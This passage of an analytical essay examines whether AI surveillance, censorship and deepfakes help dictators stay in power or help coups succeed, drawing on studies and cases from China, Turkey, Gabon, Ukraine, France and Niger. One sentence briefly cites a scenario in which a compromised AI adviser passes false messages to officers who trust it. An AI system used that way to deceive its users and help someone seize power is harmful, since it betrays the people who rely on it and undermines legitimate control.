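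They also found that repression helped fund new technology. Companies that won a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its own population may therefore improve such tools and make them easier for other rulers to buy.

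It is less clear whether AI has made control cheaper overall. Law quotes an estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, about 12 per cent more than its official military budget. AI may make it cheaper to watch each person but also encourage the state to watch more people.

### Whether the tools keep rulers in power

Dictatorships that face fewer protests do not necessarily stay in power longer. Frantz and colleagues examined protests and time in power in dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017. They combined experts' ratings of six practices, including social media monitoring, internet filtering and internet shutdowns, into an index of digital repression. When a dictatorship's score rose by one point, which is slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of a protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average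 of 58 per cent.

The results for survival were weaker. Regimes that scored one point higher had an annual risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, where the average was 3.7 per cent. If digital repression caused the whole difference, a one-point increase would reduce the chance of collapse over ten years from about 31 to 22 per cent. But when Frantz and colleagues tracked changes within each regime, increases in digital repression had a near-zero and statistically insignificant effect on survival. The difference between regimes was also statistically insignificant under two other standard methods.

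This study finds that durable dictatorships use more digital repression, but it does not show that the repression helps them last. Stable, well-organised regimes may simply be better able to buy and operate the tools. Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg, in *Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age*, argue that regimes which are already repressive offline take a larger share of their foreign internet investment from other autocracies, and that this investment makes it easier to use the internet for repression. Mahon and Walker (2025), in *Russia's Digital Repression Landscape*, stress that Russia's online controls extend methods much older than the internet.

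Having the technology is not enough to make a regime repress covertly either. Daminov, a researcher at Central European University who compared 83 non-democratic regimes, notes that some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some less advanced ones use it much more.

The bias can also make surveillance look less effective than it is. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022), governments decide how much to spend on preventing dissent partly by predicting what their opponents will do. If the rulers in most danger buy the most surveillance, a simple comparison could make it look useless. The Chinese studies follow the same places over time and try to allow for earlier repression or unrest, so they are better evidence of cause than comparisons between countries. However, they measure order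 in counties and prefectures, and cannot show whether the national government would have fallen without surveillance.

Some heavily repressive regimes have fallen. Tunisia's government had the third-highest average score in the ranking by Frantz and colleagues, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, and protesters overthrew it in 2011. Sudan also ranked near the top, and its army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019 after months of protests.

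Frantz and colleagues also report that coups brought down about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9 per cent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. The share that fell to protests rose from 16 to 23 per cent. Crediting AI with the change would be a mistake, because coups had already become less common before governments had modern facial recognition. The figures also end before the recent wave of coups in Africa.

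### What surveillance can reveal about officers

Controlling the public can indirectly protect a ruler from his army. Large protests can encourage officers to attempt a coup, and can force soldiers to choose between firing on civilians and disobeying orders. If the police arrest the organisers first, the soldiers may never face that choice. The United States Institute of Peace's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) and Waging Nonviolence (2022) warn that digital repression reduces the chance that security forces will defect from a regime.

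A ruler could also watch the officers. Egypt's government reportedly put software on dissidents' phones that could read their emails, follow their movements and identify their contacts, and it used the information to arrest at least 33 people. The same software on an officer's phone might reveal unexplained meetings with other commanders. Officers might also stay loyal merely because they suspect they are being monitored. In the earlier game, each of the two commanders had to be 60 per cent sure of the other. If suspicion of monitoring lowered their confidence from 70 to 50 per cent, both would stay loyal even if nobody discovered a plot.

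But tools for watching the public may reveal little about generals. Frantz and colleagues note that China often leaves posts about local corruption uncensored so its leaders can monitor local officials. This works because citizens can see when an official takes a bribe, but they do not hear generals' private conversations. Senior officers also have legitimate reasons to meet, and some know enough about intelligence work to leave their phones behind.

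Plots are also rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. In an army with 5,000 officers, ten of them plotting, a system that flags 90 per cent of plotters and 2 per cent of other officers would identify nine plotters and about 100 innocent people. Only about one in twelve flagged officers would be guilty. A ruler who dismissed them all would lose many loyal commanders and, as with any purge, risk provoking a coup.

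If Singh is right that many officers choose a side only once a coup has begun, no surveillance system can detect their decision beforehand. The ruler also has to trust whoever runs the system. A disloyal intelligence chief would know which officers were unhappy and could recruit them instead of reporting them.

*Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) offers the most relevant statistical evidence about threats from inside a regime. It covers 81 authoritarian countries from 2000 to 2014 and finds that rulers were more likely to stay in power where their governments used more online disinformation. Yoo and Moon argue that disinformation helps a ruler justify purges and discourages rival elites from organising. The finding suggests that digital tools can help rulers against insiders as well as crowds, but here too the link may not be causal, and the data end before today's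 generative AI.

### The dictator's information problem

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn the concentration of information, once a weakness of dictatorships, into an advantage. *Spirals of Delusion*, by Farrell, Newman and Wallace, replies that AI may instead make a dictator's mistakes worse. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) restates their reasoning. Officials whose careers depend on good results falsify their figures, and citizens hide their opinions. AI trained on this information repeats its errors. In a democracy, journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose some mistakes of this kind, but a dictator has silenced the people who might correct him.

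Repression can make the data misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose 40 per cent of citizens oppose the ruler and one in ten of them says so online, so the ruler sees opposition from 4 per cent of the population. After a crackdown, opposition grows to 50 per cent, but only one opponent in 50 still says so online. Visible opposition falls to 1 per cent, and a system that relied on that figure would wrongly indicate that the crackdown had reduced opposition.

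Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested a version of this argument on Chinese censorship. According to Farrell, Yang used 10 million Weibo posts and a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge how politically sensitive a post was. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censors became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. People who have censored themselves for years leave few examples of what they might say in a crisis, so the system is least reliable during crises, when the government most needs it.

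More data from the same censored source hardly helped. According to Farrell, accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could write more freely. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang notes that data from democracies can also improve the AI that authoritarian governments use for repression. Law is more doubtful about foreign data as a remedy, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad. He cites research suggesting that such data cannot fully make up for the bias. During the protests against China's Covid restrictions, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for.

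Farrell's conclusion is persuasive for systems that predict opinion or recognise new kinds of dissent, but it applies less well to systems that identify people. A camera system can match a protester's face to an identity photograph without any data on her beliefs, and a ticket office can report a blacklisted passenger who has never posted anything online. Repression damages records of what people think much more than records of where they go, which is probably why Yang's results and those of Beraja and colleagues can both be right.

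Rulers also have other ways to learn about discontent, including secret opinion polls and petitions. A reader commenting on Farrell's essay argued that the Chinese Communist Party had survived since 1949 mainly because of a cohesive elite and close ties between party and army, and had never needed especially accurate data about public opinion. That seems a fair objection to any claim that bad data will bring down the regime. If the reader is right, AI surveillance may not be what keeps the regime in power either.

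The information problem could still affect the risk of coups through rulers' decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a dictator safer for now but makes losing power later more dangerous for him. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes a serious mistake more likely. AI could add to this problem if his officials chose systems that produced the answers he wanted. He might then face fewer plots in ordinary years but a more dangerous crisis after a lost war or an economic collapse.

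### The same tools in democracies

A democratically elected leader who wanted to escape the limits on his power could build a surveillance state partly from existing systems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems under different kinds of government. They used procurement notices, audits, leaked material and investigative reports to trace each system from its original purpose to its current use, and looked for features that could help a government avoid oversight or repress people.

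| System | Place | Purpose | Feature that could enable abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading vehicle licence plates | Private customers can share data with police through informal agreements |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Police have wide discretion over when to use them |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | The system wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
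| Lavender | Gaza, by Israel's army | Identifying militants | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing | Police combine many kinds of personal data to single out Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by facial recognition | Police use the system to find protesters |

Sania and colleagues expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. Poor oversight, broad access to data and vague rules appeared under both. Abuse also didn't require especially advanced AI. In Xinjiang, the cameras were sophisticated, but the authorities used simple rules to decide whom to detain.

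Sfera shows how a government can turn a convenient service into a political tool. Moscow introduced it as a quick way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some past protesters in Moscow said police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest was planned. Russian law exempts security agencies from its limits on the use of biometric data.

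Six cases cannot show how common such abuse is, and the researchers chose systems that already had a substantial public record. They also left the question of what prevents abuse to later work, though an answer is essential for judging how far the danger extends to democracies. Their cases suggest part of one. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck in a pilot, let outside evaluators examine it and abandoned it after audits found bias. The city could correct its mistake because the auditors had access to the system and officials were willing to act on the findings. A leader consolidating power would have good reason to remove such auditors before expanding the system.

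## Can new media or faked news tip a coup?

Surveillance matters mostly before a coup begins. Once soldiers are in the streets, each side tries to convince undecided officers that it is winning. Cheaper, faster or fabricated information could change the result if Singh is right, but should matter much less if force and loyalty decide coups. Even under Singh's theory, it isn't obvious which side would gain, because a technology that lets plotters reach the army also lets the ruler respond to them.

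### Why a tweet is not a broadcast

Early on 30 April 2019, the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó released a video calling on officers to turn against President Nicolás Maduro. Within 12 hours the uprising had fizzled and the military had not defected (Sabatini 2019, *In Venezuela, Waiting for Guaidó*).

Singh blamed the failure on Guaidó's use of Twitter. In an interview reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups*, he said that a commander who saw the appeal there could not know how many other officers had seen it. The commander would probably guess that few had, since military intelligence could punish an officer for following Guaidó's account. Singh told GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed* that a viral tweet reaches about 2 per cent of a population over five days, while everyone in the military hears a broadcast at the same time. Even a message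 with twenty times the reach of that tweet would reach only 40 per cent of officers, well short of the 60 per cent confidence each commander needed in the two-commander game.

The Venezuelan case is an imperfect test of Twitter, because Guaidó's message had other faults. He appeared with low-ranking soldiers behind him, and Singh thought generals beside him would have made a very different impression. Singh had also been less certain three years earlier, when he told the radio programme On the Media that the effect of social media was still unclear. He thought social media would matter more as they came closer to reaching a very large number of people quickly and creating common knowledge. Live streams and phone alerts arguably come closer to doing both than tweets did.

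Edward Luttwak changed his advice about broadcasting in the preface to the revised edition of his handbook, *Coup d’État* (2016). He writes that plotters can no longer gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even a very small country may now have a dozen stations, and broadcasting matters less as people turn to social media. Singh agrees that plotters have lost the convenience of a single national broadcaster, but still thinks they need one message that everyone hears.

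On either view, a fragmented media system should hurt plotters more than rulers. Plotters have to persuade most of the army that the outcome is already decided, while a ruler who is still free only has to show that it isn't, which may take just one working channel.

Tucker (2016), in *Tweeting Turkey*, reaches a similar conclusion by supposing that each potential supporter joins a coup once enough others have. In an invented example with 100 commanders, 10 join at once, 20 more join when they see 10 others, 30 more when they see 30, and the last 40 when they see 60. Support grows from 10 to 30 to 60 to 100. If live pictures of resistance make the group of 20 wait for 15 others instead of 10, support stops at 10, even though the other 80 commanders are as willing to join as before.

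Tucker expected social media to discourage coup attempts, make more of them fail, and force plotters to recruit more people beforehand. He expected stronger effects where more people used social media. Africa's record since 2020 does not fit these predictions well, because attempts became more frequent and most succeeded. But Tucker also thought that the few attempts still made would eventually succeed more often, and that undemocratic countries might follow a different pattern. These qualifications make his argument compatible with almost any success rate, so the number of attempts is a better test of it.

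### Turkey, 2016

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The plotters captured the state broadcaster and had a newscaster read their statement, which named no leader. They needed undecided commanders to believe that the coup had already won. Singh told On the Media that the statement lacked credibility. When a general shows his face, people infer that he expects to succeed, because otherwise he would not take the risk. They cannot infer this from seeing a newscaster. The plotters had also left the private channel CNN Türk on the air.

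The plotters communicated much better among themselves. Bellingcat's *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (2016) begins at about 21:15, with a major telling a WhatsApp group that he would make announcements there and pass members' news on to Ankara. Several members confirmed immediately. According to Bellingcat's analysis, the group included two brigadiers and eleven colonels and dealt mainly with land forces in Istanbul and Sakarya. Other groups probably existed for the rest of the country.

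Members of a group chat can see who else belongs and watch them answer, which avoids the problem that made private messages fail in the two-commander game. But these officers had already joined the coup, and the chat gave a commander outside the group no reason to think anyone else was joining.

At around midnight, one plotter warned the group that they had to silence private television stations, according to Techdirt's *This Is What It Was Like To Take Part* (2016). Shortly afterwards, Erdoğan addressed the country by video call on the private channels that were still broadcasting. Healy's *facetiming the coup* (2016) compares this with 1981, when King Juan Carlos of Spain went on television and called for the arrest of the officers behind a coup. Erdoğan apparently could not get to a studio, so he used a phone, but like the king he depended on television to reach everybody at once.

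Nobody in the WhatsApp group mentioned the president's speech, but Bellingcat saw its effects in the messages that followed. According to its analysis, quoted by Techdirt, most units began asking for support because large crowds of civilians were surrounding them. The plotters gave increasingly desperate orders to use lethal force, but these failed.

False rumours also spread on Twitter that night that Erdoğan was in a plane over Germany, asking for asylum. The rumours favoured the plotters, but his live video call dispelled them, because in 2016 few viewers had reason to suspect that such a call was forged.

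Singh's theory predicts that this coup would fail, since the plotters never controlled what the army and the public heard. The view that force decides coups also predicts failure, because a faction led partly by colonels was fighting other parts of the state and had no reserves to send when its units asked for help. The order of events suggests that information mattered, since the speech came first, then the crowds, then the units' calls for help. But the crowds physically obstructed the tanks as well as sending a signal, so ordinary people played a larger part than either Singh or Luttwak allows.

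The coup might also have failed without the video call. Small Wars Journal (2025) cites forecasts by Andy Beger and Mike Ward that, going into 2016, ranked Turkey as the 11th most likely country to have a failed coup. They made those forecasts before the call, though the high ranking may mostly reflect a high risk of any coup attempt.

### Gabon, 2019

A video is much less useful to a ruler if people doubt that it is real. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in 2018 and was not seen in public for months. At the end of December, the government released a video of his New Year's address, in which he looked stiff and unwell. According to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, many people, including the opposition politician Bruno Ben Moubamba, called it a deepfake, an AI forgery. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and failed.

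Writers on synthetic media often cite this case as the example of a suspected fake leading to a coup. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) reports that forensic analysis found no manipulation in the video, and that the plotters cited the video as part of their motivation. It concludes that the mere idea of deepfakes helped worsen an unstable situation.

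The plotters' words do not support the strongest version of that story. In the statement that Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* quotes, they condemned the people who kept putting Bongo on display, calling him "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties". They were complaining that the government was exhibiting a real man who was too ill to rule, not that it had forged a video of him.

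Public suspicion may still have encouraged the soldiers by making the government look weak. MIT's account suggests they saw the instability as an opportunity. Yet people had good reason to distrust the government before anyone mentioned deepfakes, because it had given vague and sometimes conflicting accounts of the president's health. Censorship added to the distrust. The authorities later withdrew the accreditation of a Radio France Internationale correspondent who had reported on Bongo's condition, and threatened the news agency Bloomberg with legal action over a report that he was in hospital in London.

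To win, the plotters needed other officers to believe that Bongo could no longer govern and that the rest of the army was ready to act on this. The video was some evidence that he couldn't govern, but none that the army was ready to act. Singh's theory therefore predicts that the attempt would attract few followers, as does the force view if the rebels had few troops. The Gabon case is evidence that a genuine video can fail to reassure people, but not that a fake one can win a coup.

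### Forged generals and a forged coup

The closest thing to a fabricated coup announcement aimed at soldiers comes from Ukraine. On 7 November 2023, two fake videos appeared in which the commander-in-chief, General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, denounced President Volodymyr Zelensky. The Kyiv Post traced the first to a Russian Telegram channel. StopFake, a fact-checking site, transcribed a version in which the fake Zaluzhnyi told soldiers to disobey their commanders and enter Kyiv with their weapons.

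The forgery had most of what Singh looks for in an announcement. It showed a famous general, named and on camera, speaking directly to the army. But no troops marched on the capital. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) noted awkward gestures and facial expressions in the videos, while StopFake considered the one it examined a high-quality fake. The bigger problem may have been that Zaluzhnyi was alive, free and in daily contact with his officers, so any soldier who wondered about the order could ask his own commander.

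An earlier fake video, from March 2022, showed Zelensky telling his army to surrender. Hackers placed it on a Ukrainian news site and put the same message on a television channel's news ticker. It was so crude that even pro-Kremlin accounts admitted it was fake, though they boasted that it had led some Ukrainian troops to surrender. DFRLab concluded that, as of April 2024, such videos had not fooled a broad audience. A deception aimed at a smaller group worked better. In a video call, hackers used altered footage of former president Petro Poroshenko to get members of Ukraine's International Legion to agree with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky, and blamed a poor connection for the visual flaws.

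A faked private call can deceive a few people, but they still won't know what everyone else believes. Thousands of people can check a video that is public enough to reach everyone. Better AI will remove the awkward gestures in faked videos, and probably already has, but this tradeoff will remain.

France had a larger scare in December 2025. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso made a fake news report in which television journalists described a military takeover in Paris led by an unnamed colonel. He learned the technique from YouTube tutorials, according to News Central TV's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video*. He earned seven euros from the clip, which he posted on TikTok on 9 December. It then spread on Facebook, where it passed 12 million views.

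According to press reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm*, the video led an African head of state to ask President Emmanuel Macron what was happening. Facebook at first refused to remove it, saying it broke no rules. The teenager who had posted it took it down himself after journalists contacted him.

No French military unit is known to have moved. For the video to matter, French officers would have had to believe that some of their colleagues had seized power, but officers near Paris could see that the streets were normal. Even if each of the 12 million views had come from a different person in France, the video would have reached only about 18 per cent of the population, spread over several days. Nobody was attempting a coup, so both theories predict that nothing would happen, and the episode cannot help to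 choose between them.

The episode does show that foreign leaders are the easiest to fool, since they know less about events in Paris than a French captain does. Foreign governments can affect whether a coup lasts, as they did in Benin that same month, and a false report that the president had already fallen might delay their help for a few hours. But in this case the foreign leader asked the French president about it.

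### What fakes do to real announcements

Fakes could matter without fooling anyone, if they made officers doubt genuine announcements. Recall the commander who leads one regiment among many and joins a coup if he thinks its chance of success is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. He hears on television that the army has taken power. Let *f* be the share of such announcements that he thinks are fake, and *s* the chance that a coup succeeds if its announcement is genuine. Assume that a fake announcement has no viable coup behind it. His estimate of the chance of success is then:

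*p = s × (1 − f)*

If a genuine announcement always meant success (*s* = 1), he would join if 1 − *f* were greater than 6/11. That means he would join if he thought fewer than 5/11 of such announcements, or about 45 per cent, were fake. This threshold is lower if genuine announcements are less reliable.

| Chance that a coup with a genuine announcement succeeds | Share of fakes above which he stays loyal |
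|---|---|
| 100% | 45% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 70% | 22% |
| 60% | 9% |

If he thought genuine announcements led to success only half the time, which is close to the long-run success rate of coups, he would stay loyal even if there were no fakes.

A commander who can recognise a fake must still consider whether his colleague will believe a real announcement. Suppose he knows the general's voice and is certain that the announcement is real. In the two-commander version of the game, he still needs to be more than 60 per cent sure that the other will join, so he refuses if he thinks there is a 40 per cent chance or more that his colleague will dismiss the broadcast as a fake. A widespread rumour that announcements are often forged could therefore stop even officers who know that this one is real.

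Forgery also weakens the signal that Singh thought was missing in Turkey, a general's face on television. His appearance is persuasive because he will probably go to prison or die if the coup fails. Once officers know that anyone can fake such an appearance without a general taking that risk, they learn less from a real one.

The same doubt weakens a government's denials. Suppose the plotters' announcement has left the commander 70 per cent sure that the coup will succeed. A video then appears of the president, apparently free and giving orders. Such a video appears in 90 per cent of failing coups, but the president's supporters manage to produce a convincing one in only 10 per cent of succeeding coups. Out of 100 such coups, 30 fail, 27 of them with a video, and 70 succeed, seven of them with a video. Given the video, the chance that the coup succeeds is 7 ÷ (7 + 27), or about 21 per cent,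 so the commander stays loyal.

If AI lets the president's supporters produce a convincing video in 60 per cent of the coups that succeed, 42 successful coups will have a video instead of seven. The chance that a coup with a video succeeds is then 42 ÷ (42 + 27), or about 61 per cent, so the commander joins even if the video is real.

When nobody believes announcements, whether plotters or rulers lose more probably depends on what the coup still needs. Plotters who need other units to join them suffer, because unsure officers tend to wait. Plotters who already hold the president and only need the rest of the army to stay in barracks may benefit, because a denial from a minister or an escaped president persuades fewer people. Senior officers can also give orders in person to people who know them. If this is right, synthetic media would add to the advantages that generals and incumbents already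 have and do little for a small group of outsiders.

Armies can reduce the damage on both sides. Wilde (2025) argues in *Pyrite or Panic?* that institutional backstops against deepfakes are preferable to digital ones. For example, an army that requires officers to confirm unusual orders with someone they know does not depend on anyone's ability to judge a video. This would help less if the false message came through a channel officers already trusted, like the compromised AI adviser in Davidson and colleagues' scenario.

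### Niger, August 2026

The failed coup in Niger was a harder test of these ideas than the French video, because the shooting was real. During the night of 28 August, young soldiers attacked the air base at Niamey's airport and tried to take the presidential palace and national television. Most came from the special forces, which had suffered heavy losses against jihadist groups. State television went off the air for just over an hour and returned at about ten in the morning, according to *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace* (Ehigiator, 2026).

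Reports differ on who controlled the station in the meantime. The Russian magazine Profile's *В Нигере подавили мятеж военнослужащих на авиабазе в Ниамее* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said the mutineers had taken control of it. Ehigiator reports only that soldiers had blocked access to it.

It is also unclear whether the mutineers made a proper announcement. allAfrica's *Attempted Coup* describes a statement issued from the air base in the name of the "Armed Forces for the Restoration of the Fatherland", which said that General Abdourahamane Tiani was no longer head of state. But the Catholic news agency Fides, in allAfrica's *Le putsch militaire et les accusations portées contre les « puissances étrangères »* (2026), reported that the mutineers had made no political demands. If journalists could not agree on what the mutineers had announced, few officers can have assumed that all their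 colleagues had heard it.

The mutineers needed two groups to believe that they were winning. One was the army outside the capital. A European diplomat told the Associated Press that the mutineers were seeking support from soldiers stationed elsewhere, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026). Some troops did set out for Niamey, but an analyst quoted in AsiaOne's *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026) could not say which side they meant to support, and the troops themselves may not have decided.

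The other group was the presidential guard. Security sources told Reuters that it rallied to Tiani, according to Daily Maverick's *Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026). The mutineers outnumbered the guard, but the guard had many armoured vehicles. After long negotiations, some mutineers surrendered. That evening the guard attacked the rest, with support from Russian forces using drones. Radio France Internationale, in allAfrica's *Des dizaines d'arrestations parmi les soldats mutinés, retour au calme à Niamey* (2026), judged the Russian contribution decisive, although Russia's Africa Corps is thought to have had only 200 to 300 people in the country.

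False reports spread throughout the day. Social media users claimed that the head of the national gendarmerie had joined the mutineers, which nobody had verified. Tamtaminfo's *Niamey sous assaut informationnel* (2026) lists a forged defence ministry communiqué and a clip of an armoured vehicle near a palace that came from a 2025 exercise. Tamtaminfo, a local site sympathetic to the government, suspects French involvement but concedes that public evidence does not formally establish it. None of the fakes it describes required AI. People had relabelled old footage and altered screenshots, which already took little money or time.

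Both theories predicted failure here too. Singh would expect little from junior officers without a clear national broadcast. Scholars of counterbalancing would expect a well-armed guard with foreign support to defend a ruler if his fall would threaten the guard itself. But Tiani's behaviour helps separate the two theories. He had not appeared in public by Sunday morning, more than a day after the shooting began. When Maduro stayed silent for 12 hours in 2019, Singh said this made him look weak. By Singh's reasoning, a missing ruler, an hour without state television and rumours of a senior defection should all have encouraged officers to change sides, but the guard stayed loyal.

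This is evidence for the force view, though not overwhelming. While the fighting continued, the defence minister went on television and dismissed the revolt as an outburst by undisciplined soldiers. The mutineers who surrendered after talks may have done so because they no longer expected anyone to join them. Two weeks later Tiani dismissed the chief of the armed forces, according to ActuNiger's *le Général Tiani remanie le commandement militaire après la mutinerie de Niamey* (2026). He may have doubted the high command's loyalty, or only blamed it for being caught by surprise.

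### Evidence from many countries

Researchers know much less about how phones and the internet affect coups than about how media affect protest. In GIJN's *What Makes Governments Resistant to Coups?*, written after the Turkish coup attempt, the political scientists Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland judged that social media were too new, and coups too rare, for a direct test. They instead used a related measure, which scored 125 countries from 1980 to 2010 on how much credible economic data their governments published.

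Countries that published more information had fewer coups. Among democracies in the most transparent quarter, no leader lost power irregularly between 1980 and 2004. Autocracies with below-average transparency had substantially more coups than more transparent ones. Hollyer and his co-authors think that well-informed citizens know how their neighbours feel about the government and can mobilise quickly, which deters plotters. The same knowledge makes protests against an autocrat more likely, so openness protects him from his officers but puts him in more danger from the public.

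They considered this broadly consistent with the idea that social media reduce coup attempts, but it is weak evidence for that idea. Stable, well-run states publish more statistics and may avoid coups for other reasons. Official figures are also open to everyone, while only members see what is said in a private chat group. Hollyer and his co-authors made this point themselves, warning that social media might split citizens into narrow groups that do not know what the others have seen.

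Shutdowns and censorship are hard to study because they can follow a coup as well as influence it. In Myanmar in 2021, the army silenced the press and restricted the internet after taking power. *Coups and the dynamics of media freedom* (Bjørnskov, Freytag and Gutmann, 2022) finds that media freedom is unlikely to fall after failed coups or coups against autocracies. It is more at risk when a coup succeeds against a democracy with a moderate or large government. A study using yearly figures could therefore link successful coups to restricted media even if the restrictions came afterwards. To tell whether restrictions helped a coup succeed, researchers would need hour-by-hour records of who cut off what.

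The small number of coups limits even a careful study. Powell and Thyne's list implies about 35 attempts from 2011 to October 2023. Suppose about half succeeded, and a researcher compared 18 attempts in countries with heavy social media use with 17 in the rest. The two groups' success rates would have to differ by about 33 percentage points to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. If social media raised or lowered an attempt's chance of success by 10 or 20 points, she would probably miss it.

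## Is expertise what plotters lack, and can AI supply it?

AI could help plotters long before they announce a coup, by giving them skills they would otherwise have to learn or recruit. That would make coups easier only if a lack of skill is what stops them now. Senior officers succeed more often than junior ones, but they have more authority as well as more experience, so the difference may not be due to skill. It is more informative to look at what went wrong for plotters who had good instructions or training.

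### A cookery book for coups

Edward Luttwak wrote his handbook *Coup d'État* in 1968 while working as an oil consultant in London, according to The Point. In the preface to the first edition, he compared it to a cookery book and said it aimed at "enabling any lay person equipped with enthusiasm" to carry out a coup, given the right ingredients. He added that if more people learned how, coups would only become more democratic. He was at least half joking, and in the 2016 preface he wrote that he had never meant to supply a genuine do-it-yourself manual and had wanted to explain the politics of newly independent states.

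By 2016 Luttwak's *Coup d'État* had gone through seven editions in English and nineteen in other languages. Coup attempts had peaked in the mid-1960s, before the book appeared, and they later became rarer. If plotters had mainly lacked general instructions, the book should have led to more coups. The decline is only weak evidence that the instructions made no difference, because much else changed and rulers could read them too. Security officials from more than one country told Luttwak that the book had influenced their defences, and its publisher credits it with inspiring precautions around the world.

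The sales don't show that know-how is scarce either, because people buy books about coups out of curiosity or for a university course. Early admirers of this one included the novelist John le Carré and the historian Eric Hobsbawm.

A few plotters did own Luttwak's handbook. Luttwak writes that its use has been documented in two successive coups in the Philippines. The earliest user for whom he has firm evidence is Mohammad Oufkir, Morocco's defence minister and the most powerful man in the country after King Hassan II. In August 1972, air force jets, reportedly acting on Oufkir's orders, fired on the king's plane. The king survived, loyal troops protected him, and Oufkir was dead by the end of the day. Investigators found a heavily annotated copy of the French edition on Oufkir's desk.

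A second manual, *How to Stage a Military Coup* by Ken Connor and David Hebditch, turned up in the house of a man who took part in a failed 2014 plot in the Gambia. Gookins (2020), in *Book Review*, mentions a copy that the FBI seized from coup planners in north Georgia. They may have been involved in the same plot, since one of the Gambian plotters lived in Atlanta. Gookins, a US Army major, found the manual entertaining but thought much of its advice was obvious.

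Even if coup manuals have no effect on whether a plot succeeds, investigators will find more of them among failed plotters, because police search the homes of plotters who lose, while those who win control the police. Suppose 100 plots succeed and 100 fail, and the leaders of 20 in each group own a manual. If investigators search the homes of 80 per cent of the losers and 5 per cent of the winners, they will find about 16 manuals among the losers and one among the winners.

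### Trained plotters without an army

The Gambian plot is a better test of the value of expertise than the manual found with it, because the plot's leader was unusually well trained. Lamin Sanneh had commanded the guard that protected President Yahya Jammeh. According to the Pulitzer Center, he had also studied at Sandhurst, Britain's military academy, and at the National Defense University in Washington. After falling out with Jammeh, he fled to the United States and recruited other exiles, including US Army veterans. He wrote a six-page strategy that listed eight assumptions, including that local partners would not leak the plan and that the security forces would not resist.

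The plan depended on 160 Gambian soldiers joining the exiles. Papa Faal, a plotter who escaped to Senegal, told American investigators that the group also expected the palace guards to drop their weapons rather than die for Jammeh, according to Marshall's FBI affidavit, *Criminal Complaint*. On the night of 30 December 2014, the guards fought back and the 160 soldiers never came. Three of the attackers died, including Sanneh.

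Writing down the eight assumptions was good practice, but the plan could work only if all of them were true. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent.

The plot may also have leaked. The FBI had been monitoring Sanneh's social media and interviewed him before he left, according to NPR (2015), and the US government warned another country in the region. Rumours had spread among Gambians abroad. One survivor said the palace had more guards than usual, but another thought the guards were taken by surprise, because otherwise the group would never have got through the checkpoints into the capital. Banka Manneh, an activist who had helped with the planning, thought Sanneh had convinced himself that soldiers were so tired of Jammeh that they would join any revolt.

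Sanneh did not know what particular soldiers would do on the night of the attempt. He could not have found this in a manual, and even the soldiers who privately promised to join may not have known what they would do.

Jammeh's own coup, in 1994, involved much less preparation. He and a few other junior officers seized power in a single day, and by some accounts they had started planning only the night before. The president took refuge on an American warship and his guards abandoned the palace. The US ambassador at the time thought the officers were surprised to find the palace in their hands. Two coups in one small country are weak evidence, but the one with the worse plan succeeded because nobody defended the government.

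A strong position can also make up for a lack of preparation. Luttwak describes how South Korea merged three military security agencies in 1977, under American pressure, to respond better to North Korean commando attacks. When an assassin killed President Park Chung Hee two years later, General Chun Doo Hwan, who headed the merged agency, used it to take power. Luttwak thinks Chun could not have done this if the three agencies had still been competing.

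### Brazil's missing general

The plotters in Brazil had training and position. President Jair Bolsonaro, a former military man, lost the 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and tried to stay in power. In September 2025, a Supreme Court panel convicted him and seven others by four votes to one, according to the newspaper Correio Braziliense (2025). Justice Cristiano Zanin, who voted with the majority, found that they had formed an armed criminal organisation. The newspaper also reported that they had encouraged the protest camps outside army barracks and sought support for a coup.

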